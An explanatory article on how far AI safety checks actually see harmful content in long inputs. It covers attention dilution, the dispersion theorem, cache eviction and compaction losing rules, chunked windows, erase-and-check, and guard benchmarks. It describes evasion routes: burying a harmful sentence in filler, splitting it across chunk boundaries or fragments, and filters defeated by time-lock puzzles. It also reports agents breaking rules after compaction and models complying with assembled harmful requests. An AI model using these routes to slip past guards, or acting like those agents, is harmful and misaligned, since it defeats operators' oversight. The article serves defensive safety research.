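# Can an AI model's safety judgment be guaranteed to see the harmful content?

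## How a model judges harm and where content can be lost

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, use safety checks to decide whether a request or its answer is harmful enough to block. Most research on these checks examines how well they judge content, such as whether they can recognize a disguised harmful request or tell a chemistry lesson from a recipe for poison gas. But a check can also fail before judgment matters, because the harmful words never reach it or reach it among so many other words that they barely affect the result. These failures matter more as inputs grow. People now give models whole books, code bases, and the records of agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) that have run for hours.

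For example, a user might upload a 30,000-word document and tell the model to follow the instructions in it. One sentence of about 20 words contains a harmful request, and the rest of the document is harmless. When researchers build such a document for a test, they call the harmless text filler.

### Tokens, attention and the context window

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the document is about 40,000 tokens long and the harmful sentence about 25. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists windows of up to a million tokens for several recent models and 200,000 for others, so the document fits easily in either. That is only weak assurance that the model will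 notice the harmful sentence, because the same page warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

Part of the reason lies in attention, the step in which a model weighs every earlier token to decide what to draw on. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Every earlier token has a key, a list of the same length, and a value, which holds the information that the token can pass on. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model averages the values under those weights. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, write the step in one line:

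Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results over all tokens.

The weights must add up to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others, however small. As an invented example, suppose each token of the harmful sentence scores high enough to count for as much as 100 tokens of filler. The sentence would get 90% of the weight on a 300-token page, but only 6% in the 40,000-token document. This fall in a passage's weight as other text accumulates around it is called attention dilution. A real model runs many attention steps side by side in dozens of layers, and some of those steps pick out a relevant passage much more sharply than in this example. But sharpness can only help so much,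 and the dispersion theorem establishes this limit for all models whose scores stay within fixed bounds.

### Where harm is judged

Developers train the model that writes the answer to refuse harmful requests. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called its activations, which define a point in a space of many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers found that refusal corresponds to a direction in that space. Removing this direction from the activations of chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests made them refuse less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

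A guard classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. Its unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that it labels unsafe, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. A guard can get a perfect score on either measure by giving every input the same label. Some guards read only the prompt, and others only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing.

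The remaining judge is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard classifier to make the decision. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more elaborate probe that gives a harm score at every token.

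In long text, a probe that scores every token can detect harm at the harmful sentence itself, even if the model gives that sentence little weight afterwards. But if the probe scores only the end of the prompt, it depends on the information that attention has carried there.

### Four points of loss

The model may never receive the harmful sentence. Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and answers, sets a token limit for each of its filters. In August 2026 the limit for most of them was 10,000, according to Google Cloud, and the 40,000-token document is four times that length. In mid-2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, text over the limit lowered the accuracy of detection and the service returned no error. Now, when a filter detects nothing in a text over its limit, the service reports that it skipped the check rather than that it found no match. This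 at least lets the customer choose between failing closed, which blocks whatever the check could not examine, and failing open, which lets it through.

Text that reaches the model may still be lost later. As a model writes, it uses stored keys and values from earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up more memory with every token, so engineers shrink it by eviction, which deletes some entries according to a rule, often based on how much attention each token has drawn. Chen and colleagues tested five eviction rules on prompts containing several instructions and found that some instructions lost many more of their entries than others, to the point where the models ignored them.

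Compaction deletes text more directly. When an agent's history grows too long, software replaces the older part with a short summary, which the model itself writes in the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The summary may omit a rule rather than a harmful request, and this can do as much damage because some requests are harmful only in light of a rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a programming task with three rules against cheating and found that the first summary dropped about one of them on average.

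A model may also give the harmful sentence too little weight, even when the log records that the whole document went in. Its verdict then reflects the other 39,975 tokens. Guard classifiers are especially prone to this because their developers train them almost entirely on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that recall on unsafe content fell by an average of about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs they tested.

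Finally, a model may process the sentence, detect that it is harmful and answer anyway. This misjudgment is at the boundary of the subject because no content was lost, so delivering content to the model more reliably would not fix it.

### Telling coverage from recognition

Two properties need separate names. Coverage is the property that every part of the input comes before the check. Recognition is the check's correct verdict on what has come before it. An engineer can build for coverage. In chunked checking, for instance, software splits a text into pieces, has the check examine each piece alone, and flags the whole text if the check flags any piece. Cut into pieces of 256 words, the document would make 118 of them, and the harmful sentence would take up about a thirteenth of its piece instead of one part in 1,500 of the whole. But the check may still look straight at that piece and pass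 it. (A request scattered over several pieces is a further difficulty, since no one piece contains it.)

A missed harmful sentence looks the same from the outside whichever property failed. The simplest way to find out which one did is to remove the filler and check whether the model then gives the correct verdict. In the *LongGuard* experiments, Chen and colleagues gave six guards harmful passages inside texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, and the guards caught 47.8% of them. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, the guards caught 70.2%. To make sure that a shorter text was not enough by itself, the researchers then hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible. The guards answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time.

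Taken at face value, the guards missed about 22 passages in every 100 because of the surrounding text, and 30 even when shown the passage alone. The 22 is a net figure and counts as a coverage failure only in a loose sense, because the guards had the passage but gave it too little weight. The 30 are failures of recognition. The guards gave the verdicts behind the 24.0% figure without seeing the harmful passage, so some of their successes on the full texts probably did not depend on the passage either.

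Another approach is to look inside the model for a signal of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that it accepted lay near harmless ones. The study also asked models whether a given request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. So a model can hold the information that a request is harmful and fail to use it, in which case the content got through even though the model didn't refuse.

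Harm seems to be readable in many models, but the signal is hard to interpret. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports reading it in 12 models, but different methods of reading the same layer recovered directions nearly at right angles to each other. A probe finds a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model may not use that direction. The probe may also respond to vocabulary. On one independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

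A missing harm signal doesn't prove that the model missed the harmful content. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied three ways of disguising a harmful request, two of which suppressed the harm signal while the model processed the prompt. The signal returned, at least in part, while the model wrote its harmful answer, so the model had evidently read the request all along.

One can also test whether a model can do a harmless task hidden in exactly the same way. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through the text of books, and ended with a neutral question that required the model to put the fragments together. They did the same with harmless requests on related subjects. In the hardest arrangement, at 64,000 tokens, the open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed every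 harmless request but avoided fulfilling only 40% of the harmful ones, which an inability to find and combine the pieces can hardly explain. Fu and colleagues also sorted the model's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens and its lowest reasoning effort. They found two kinds of recognition failure: in 72.7% of all cases the model assembled the request without identifying it as harmful, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning and complied.

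The harmless twin can also show that a high safety score is misleading, because a model that overlooks a harmful request gets the same mark as one that refuses it. At 64,000 tokens, when the request stood in the text word for word, GPT-oss-20b counted as safe on 99% of the harmful requests but found and reconstructed only 75% of the harmless ones. Some of that 99% may therefore be requests that the model never found.

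### What the judge reads and what the answering model reads

A model cannot carry out a request it has not read, so there would be little to worry about if dilution or deletion hid the harmful sentence completely. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a defence on this in *RobustKV*. They reasoned that a disguise must draw attention to work, which leaves little for the harmful request underneath, so they evicted from the model's cache the tokens that received the least attention. With much of the request gone, the model could no longer give an informative answer.

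Lost content leads to harm, then, only if the judge and the answering model read differently. With a separate guard, this is easy to arrange and often happens unintentionally. For example, a filter with a limit of 10,000 tokens skips the document, while an answering model with a window of a million tokens reads all of it. The two would still read differently with equal limits, because different queries give the same tokens different weights. The guard is asked generally whether anything in the text is unsafe, while the user's instruction points the answering model towards the harmful sentence.

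When the answering model also judges the request, any loss of content that lets a harmful request through must be partial. The model has to take in enough of the request to answer it but too little to refuse. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, propose that cache eviction can produce this state, which they call "refusal-evidence dilution". They applied a compression method that passes only a quarter of the tokens to the later layers of a Llama model. The success rate of one type of attack rose from 44.0% to 50.6%, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when the attack prompts came from a different model. Their explanation for these increases is a conjecture, and it has to be reconciled with RobustKV, where eviction made the model safer. The two may be compatible because, in the method Ni and Lao tested, every token takes part in the earlier layers, so the content of a request could have passed into other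 tokens before its own were dropped. If so, the result would depend on which tokens are dropped and at what depth, not just on how many.

A model can also read the same prompt differently at different points in its answer. It generally decides whether to refuse at the start, but it keeps drawing on the prompt until the end. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, signals of both harm and refusal rose strongly during the answers to two of the three kinds of disguised request, too late to change whether the model refused. Those prompts relied on disguise rather than length, so the experiments don't show whether the same thing happens with a sentence in a 30,000-word document, though nothing in the mechanism rules it out.

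Deleted rules are a simpler case, because the model can read the entire request and lack only the reason to refuse it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents from seven model families rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After a single compaction, 30% of runs ended in a violation. In a follow-up on one of the models, GLM-5.1, Chen edited the compaction summary by hand. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen wrote it back in.

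## Proofs about attention and about checking procedures

Tests cannot cover every document that a user might upload, so guaranteeing that a check sees the harmful content requires a proof. Some existing proofs concern attention inside the model. Others concern the procedures that engineers build around it, such as cutting a text into pieces and checking each one.

### The dispersion theorem

A passage's weight falls as filler accumulates, and in standard attention the fall has no floor. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this in two steps. Their Lemma 2.1 assumes that every score lies between two fixed numbers, m and M. The difference M − m is the spread, δ. In the softmax fraction for a token's weight, the top is at most e^M, and the bottom is a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m. The weight is therefore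 at most

e^δ / n

and, by the same reasoning with the extremes the other way round, at least e^(−δ) / n. Doubling the length of the text halves both limits, so every token's weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. (The lemma also allows for a temperature, a positive constant that divides all the scores. Here it equals 1.)

Theorem 2.2 shows that the scores stay within fixed bounds in a wide class of transformers, the design behind most large language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only a finite number of different vectors can enter its first layer. The parts of a layer that process each token separately are continuous functions, which turn a bounded set of inputs into a bounded set of outputs. The attention step takes averages, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the things averaged. So the queries and keys, and therefore the scores, stay within limits that do not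 depend on the length of the text, however many layers the model has. Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, side by side. In every head that attends to the whole text, for any small weight ε, every token's attention weight is below ε once the text has more than e^δ / ε tokens.

For example, suppose one token in a text of n tokens has a score 5 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148. It gets 37% of the weight among 250 tokens, but only 0.46% among 32,000. To hold half the weight, it needs a lead of ln(n − 1), which is 5.5 in the short text and 10.4 in the long one. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that to guarantee a token a fixed share of the weight against the worst possible set of competing tokens, its lead must grow with the logarithm of the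 text's length. Logarithms grow slowly, so going from 32,000 tokens to a million adds only 3.4 to the required lead.

The theorem is about single tokens, but it extends to a sentence, because the sum of a fixed number of shrinking weights also shrinks. It does not extend to harmful material that grows along with the text. This fits a result from Chen and colleagues, who lengthened the text by repeating the harmful passage and saw no systematic drop in their guards' lean towards "unsafe".

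### What the theorem leaves open

Real texts are finite, and the theorem meaningfully limits attention at a given length only if the spread is small enough. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two Google models while the models read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.7 and had a maximum of 14.8, while in Gemma 7B it averaged 5.8 and had a maximum of 32.7. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give a single token at most 0.9% of its weight among 32,000 tokens, even if all the others have the lowest possible score. With a spread of 14.8, a token could hold half the weight among 2.6 million tokens, and at 32.7 the limit has no practical effect.

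So an average head cannot single out one token in a long document, while the sharpest heads could. The token they single out may not be the harmful one, since the spread is only the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the highest may belong to another token. One code file is also weak evidence of how these heads behave on other texts.

In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Its accuracy fell as the sets grew beyond the sizes used in training, from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, which is barely better than guessing. They also tried lowering the temperature according to how spread out the attention weights were, but this raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%.

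They also proved that in such a model dispersion must eventually cause errors. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so once a token's attention weight falls below that precision, the model gives the same answer whether or not a long run of identical filler contains the token. If the token is what makes the text harmful, that answer must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The many layers in large models help counter dispersion. The proof covers a single head, and its extension to deep models is only a sketch. In models that read in both directions and lack residual connections (paths that carry each token's activations unchanged around the attention step), one fully dispersed layer makes every later layer disperse too. Chatbots have residual connections, and their tokens mostly attend only to earlier text, so the tokens remain different from one another after a dispersed layer, and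 later layers can widen the differences again. An early head might also pick out a harmful sentence from its immediate surroundings and pass the information on. Every head that attends to the whole text must still disperse at some length, but the theorem does not give that length for a particular model.

Dilution also limits a guard that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, because each token of that reasoning draws on the text through the same attention. Bansal and colleagues proved that a token can carry a passage's signal only in proportion to the weight it gives the passage, so more reasoning helps only if some step gives the passage substantial weight. In their experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters looked for a one-line bug in a body of code or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Written reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs, but the gain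 almost disappeared on long ones. Accuracy did improve when the part of the model that produces queries was briefly retrained on the text at hand, which changes the attention scores.

Another way to avoid the theorem's limit is to let the scores grow with the length of the text. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes failures to find documents among a million tokens to dispersion, tests a method that multiplies every score by s·ln N, where N is the length and s is a constant. A token that leads another by Δ points then gets N^(sΔ) times the other's weight instead of e^Δ times, so a token that leads all the others by 1/s keeps more than half the total weight at any length. The scores no longer have fixed bounds, so the theorem does not apply. But the method magnifies any existing lead, so if a filler token outscores the harmful one, the harmful one loses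 weight faster than before.

### Attention that gives some tokens no weight

Softmax disperses attention because it gives every token some weight. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace it with entmax, a function that gives exactly zero weight to every token whose score falls below a threshold. In one version, sparsemax, a token's weight is its score minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative, and the threshold is set so that the weights add up to one. The token with a lead of 5 points then gets all the weight, whether there are 250 tokens or 32,000. More generally, adding a token with a low enough score leaves every other weight unchanged, which never happens with softmax. In their experiments, a model that used an adjustable form of entmax and was trained on sequences of 64 tokens scored 95.3% on a recall task with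 sequences of 65,000 tokens.

But the threshold also cuts off tokens that score too far below the leader. Under sparsemax, a token one point behind gets no attention, whereas softmax would give it 27% if the two were the only tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues ask what happens when entmax ignores too many tokens, and they respond by letting each head learn how strongly to scale its scores. Entmax also avoids dispersion only if the number of tokens above the threshold grows more slowly than the length of the text.

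Top-k attention keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens and applies softmax to those. Filler outside the top k can no longer take weight from them, but a relevant token in place k + 1 gets no weight. To save computation, many systems rank whole blocks of text by a summary of each block, and the model never compares the query with the tokens in a rejected block. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed k with entmax, so the number of selected blocks varies with the query. A harmful sentence must still affect its block's summary enough for the block to be selected. At the start of training, that summary is an average of the block's keys, and a 25-token sentence would supply at most 39% of the average in a block of 64, so the other tokens can still dilute it. Huang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to full attention with three quarters of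 the text left out, but an average over ordinary tasks could easily hide the occasional loss of an important sentence.

Cache eviction follows the same logic. In *Make Each Token Count*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved that eviction reduces dilution if it keeps a larger share of the weight on useful tokens than of the weight on distractors. For example, if eviction keeps the token with 0.46% of the weight among 32,000 and removes tokens that carry 99% of the remaining weight, that token's share rises to 32%. If eviction removes the token itself, its share falls to zero. The proof assumes that the useful tokens are known, but a real eviction rule has to estimate which tokens are useful.

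In all these designs, a token that the selection rule rejects at an attention step has no direct influence on that step, however harmful it is. Developers design these rules for general language tasks and make no special provision for harm.

*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2026) presents an exact index called Louver that guarantees "zero false negatives". Louver sorts the stored keys into small clusters and encloses each cluster in a ball. From the ball's centre and radius, it computes the highest score that any key inside could have. If that score is below a threshold, Louver skips the cluster. Otherwise, it computes the keys' exact scores. The guarantee is sound because a skipped cluster cannot contain a key that scores above the threshold.

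The guarantee is about scores, though, which are not the same as relevance. In one set of tests, Dehghankar and Asudeh estimated the threshold from a small sample so that the index would retrieve about 10% of the cache. On texts of 32,000 tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters found hidden facts at least as well as with full attention. Its accuracy at tracking variables through the text fell from 84% to 74%, presumably because some of the tokens it needed had scores below the threshold. Louver still beat the other methods on this task, the best of which scored 60%.

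### Covering a text with windows

Whatever happens inside the model, engineers control what goes into it. Suppose software moves a window of W words along the text, starting a new window every S words, and submits each window to the check separately. Now take a passage of L words. The last window to start at or before the passage's first word starts at most S − 1 words earlier, since otherwise another window would have started in between. The passage therefore ends at most S − 1 + L words into that window, and it fits if this number is no greater than W. So any passage of up to

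W − S + 1 words

lies whole in some window. The limit is exact. If a passage is one word longer and starts on the last word before a new window, it runs past the end of the old window, and the new window misses its first word.

When chunks don't overlap, S equals W and the guaranteed length is one word. In chunks of 256 words, a 20-word sentence can start at 256 positions, and it crosses a boundary from 19 of them. That is only 7% of positions, but an attacker who can work out where the boundaries fall can place the sentence across one.

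Overlapping the windows fixes this for short passages with little extra computation. If a new window starts every 237 words, some window contains every 20-word sentence whole, and a 30,000-word document needs 127 windows instead of 118. To cover passages of 129 words, a new window must start every 128 words, which roughly doubles the computation. The amount of computation becomes prohibitive only when the passage is almost as long as the window, and for passages of 256 words, a new window must start at every word.

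This limits how much other text can dilute a harmful sentence. A 20-word sentence is checked alongside at most 236 other words, whether the document has 1,000 words or a million, but the check may still fail to recognize the harm.

### The price in false alarms

Under the rule that one flagged piece condemns the whole text, mistakes accumulate. Suppose the check flags each harmless piece with probability p, independently of the others. It passes a given piece with probability 1 − p and all N pieces with probability (1 − p)^N. A harmless text therefore sets off a false alarm with probability

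1 − (1 − p)^N

A text of 32,000 words makes 125 chunks of 256 words. If the check flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, the false alarm rate for the whole text is about 12%, and if it flags 1%, the rate is 72%. Starting a new chunk every 128 words makes 249 overlapping chunks and raises the two rates to 22% and 92%. To hold the rate for the whole text at 1% with 125 chunks, the check could flag only about one harmless chunk in 12,000.

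Real chunks are not independent. A harmless chemistry textbook may set off the check on many pages and a shelf of novels on none, so false alarms affect fewer documents than the formula predicts. Without the assumption of independence, the false alarm rate for the whole text can lie anywhere between p and N times p. For 125 chunks and a p of 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 12.5%, so an operator has to measure the rate on real documents. An operator can also lower p by requiring stronger evidence before the check flags a chunk. Every chunk is still checked, but the check will miss more harmful passages.

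### Harm that no single window contains

Some harm is visible only when passages that are far apart are read together. For example, the first line of an agent's log might forbid emails to anyone outside the company, and the last line might show the agent sending one. The log would be harmless if the email went to a colleague instead, or if a neutral line replaced the rule. Any window too short to include both the first and last lines of the bad log is identical to a window in one of these harmless logs. A check that judges each such window separately will therefore either miss the violation or raise a false alarm on a harmless log.

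The check cannot get all three logs right, however good its judgment, because no single window contains all the information it needs. The decisive words can be at the very beginning and very end of a text, so the argument holds for any window shorter than the whole text. It also applies to harmful requests that a model must piece together from scattered fragments, as in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

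### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a more exhaustive procedure with a formal certificate. It defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter no longer flags it. The procedure deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways, runs the filter on each shortened version and on the original, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

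In the simplest case, the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a prompt. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d. One of the shortened versions must be the attacker's original prompt. If the filter flags that prompt on its own, erase-and-check must also flag it with any ending of up to d tokens. The filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without added tokens is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy of erase-and-check under attack. This limit was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 harmful prompts with a small classifier trained for the purpose.

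The certificate guarantees only that the filter will check the original prompt, so it does not cover the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 fails to recognize. It also requires the original words to remain intact, so it does not protect against an attacker who rewrites the request.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. In the table, n is the length of the received prompt, and the last column gives the approximate number for n = 100 and d = 20.

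| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check grow as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | d | 20 |
| One block anywhere | n × d | up to 2,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere | (n × d)² | up to 4 million |
| Single tokens anywhere | n^d | over 10²⁰ |

In the last case, Kumar and colleagues timed the small classifier at 0.32 seconds per prompt when erasing up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. When they checked only a random 30% of the shortened versions, the classifier still caught more than 90% of the prompts from one kind of attack, but this result was no longer certified, because the version that matters may be left out.

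False alarms were surprisingly rare. With a single block of up to 30 tokens erased anywhere in the prompt, the small classifier passed 118 of the 120 safe prompts (98.3%). The shortened versions of a prompt are nearly the same text, so the verdicts on them are far from independent. The classifier had also been trained on shortened safe prompts.

A harmful sentence of 25 tokens in a 40,000-token document has filler on either side. To guarantee isolating the sentence without knowing its length, a procedure of this kind would have to check every unbroken stretch of the document, and there are about 800 million. Chunked checking is a practical compromise that checks only a hundred or so stretches. Some filler will remain around the sentence, so the filter's record on isolated prompts no longer guarantees that it will catch the harmful content.

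Erase-and-check can handle a request whose words are scattered through the text, because one of the erased versions contains only those words. But there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to pick 25 tokens out of 40,000, far too many to check. And if the harm appears only when a model draws an inference from the fragments, the filter may still classify the right selection as harmless.

### How much a summary must keep

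Carrying a short record of earlier text forward lets a check compare distant passages with far less computation than rereading everything. Compaction already does this for agents. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, worked out how long the record must be. In their model, one function turns the history into a message of limited length before the question is known, and a second function has to answer the question from the message alone.

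Computer scientists have long studied the same problem as one-way communication. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question, and Alice may send Bob a single message. Tirmazi and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message from Alice that does so. The proof is short because the summarizer does Alice's job and the model that reads the summary does Bob's. Known lower limits on the length of Alice's message therefore also apply to summaries.

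In one of their examples, an agent has listed the software packages that a project depends on, and a user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. Because the user might ask about any package, a summary that always supports the right answer must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole set. For N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least N·log₂(U/N) bits. With 1,000 packages and 64-bit identifiers, the minimum is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for keeping the full list.

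The summary can be much shorter if it may sometimes wrongly report that a package is present. An error rate of 1% per package needs only about 6,600 bits. But if the user's list names 1,000 packages, at least one wrong match is almost certain, by the same formula as for false alarms in chunks. Reducing the error rate for the whole list to 1% takes about 16,600 bits.

These limits hold for any summarizer and any reader, no matter how capable, and compacting the summary again can lose more information but never recover it. The theorem rules out a short summary that preserves everything needed to answer any possible later question. If the developer knows in advance that a dozen safety rules will matter, the summary can still include them word for word. The theorem also assumes that whoever asks the question has not seen the summary, and the case of an attacker who has seen it remains open.

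Actual summaries can fall well short of what is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a set of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given address was in the set. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. Answering from these summaries in three runs, the model got 50.5% to 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

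For arbitrary strings, no summary of that length could have brought the error rate below about 26%. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores a compact fingerprint of a set, would have gotten about a third of the questions wrong. The summary's short length therefore explains roughly half of the errors. The rest occurred because the model used the summary to describe in general terms the kinds of addresses on the list. An exact list of strings is unusually hard to summarize in prose, so the result is weak evidence of how often a summary would lose a plainly worded rule.

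### Filters that are faster than the model

A filter that reads every word of a prompt may still be unable to determine what the prompt will make the model do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no fast prompt filter can work. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can distinguish these harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

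The proof needs several assumptions, mainly that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. The model can do enough computation to uncover the harmful instruction, but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues consider this gap realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter. Guard classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

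The theorem's weakest connection to practice is its model, which was built specifically to prove that an unfilterable model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had once seemed artificial. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any deployed model behaves like the one in the proof. The theorem does rule out a general proof that some fast filter protects every model.

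Two further theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. But they assume the model cooperates with the attacker, either through a shared secret key or through a public key of its own. Another theorem extends the result to filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them, provided certain watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) can survive the edits.

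Checking the answer does not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model, there are a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the theorem uses a definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to see in the answer.

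The theorem about fast prompt filters also doesn't cover checks with access to the model's internals. A probe can use the model's work on a puzzle without repeating it. This removes the speed disadvantage the proof depends on, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect harmful content.

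## Experiments on guard classifiers in long text

The dispersion theorem does not establish how long a text has to be before a real guard starts to miss harmful content. Researchers test this by inserting passages with a known label into harmless text, varying the length of the text, and counting the guard's mistakes.

### The LongGuard benchmark

For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues took short passages, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 existing safety benchmarks. They took filler from English Wikipedia and discarded any piece flagged by at least one of several guards. They then added filler to each passage to reach one of eight lengths, which double from 256 words to 32,768. The passage was at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between, and the filler was either random or on a related subject. This produced 30,400 texts, with 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe ones at each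 length.

The experiments covered 13 guards in 15 configurations, because two of the guards have a "controversial" label that counts as unsafe in a strict setting and as safe in a loose one. Unsafe recall fell in every configuration, by 50 points on average, while the share of safe texts that the guards labelled safe fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows unsafe recall, in percent, for six of the guards. Its last column shows the share of safe texts labelled safe at the shortest and longest lengths.

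| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe texts labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 → 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 → 77.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 → 85.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 92.6 → 98.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 → 100.0 |
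| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 → 56.9 |

A guard's performance on short text is a poor predictor of its performance on long text. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard score within three points of each other at the shortest length, but at the longest, WildGuard catches two of the 2,200 unsafe texts and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard catches more than two thirds. WildGuard's recall had already collapsed at 4,096 words, so the main reason cannot be that the longest texts exceed its underlying model's 32,000-token window.

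Chen and colleagues write that unsafe recall falls monotonically, meaning that it never rises as the text gets longer. Three rows of their results contradict this. Recall rises from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768 for NemotronGuard V2, and it rises slightly at the end of the tested range for NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4. Recall clearly declines overall, but an operator who tests a guard only at the maximum length can't assume that it does at least as well on all shorter texts.

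The small average change on safe texts is also misleading, because it averages changes in opposite directions. In 11 configurations, the guards labelled more of the safe texts safe as length grew, by about 8 points on average. These guards drifted towards calling everything safe. ShieldGemma passed every text at 16,384 words and above, so its verdict carried no information. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports a similar drift in detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page that try to redirect the model reading it). Most of these detectors missed more injections and raised fewer false alarms as the piece of text they checked grew.

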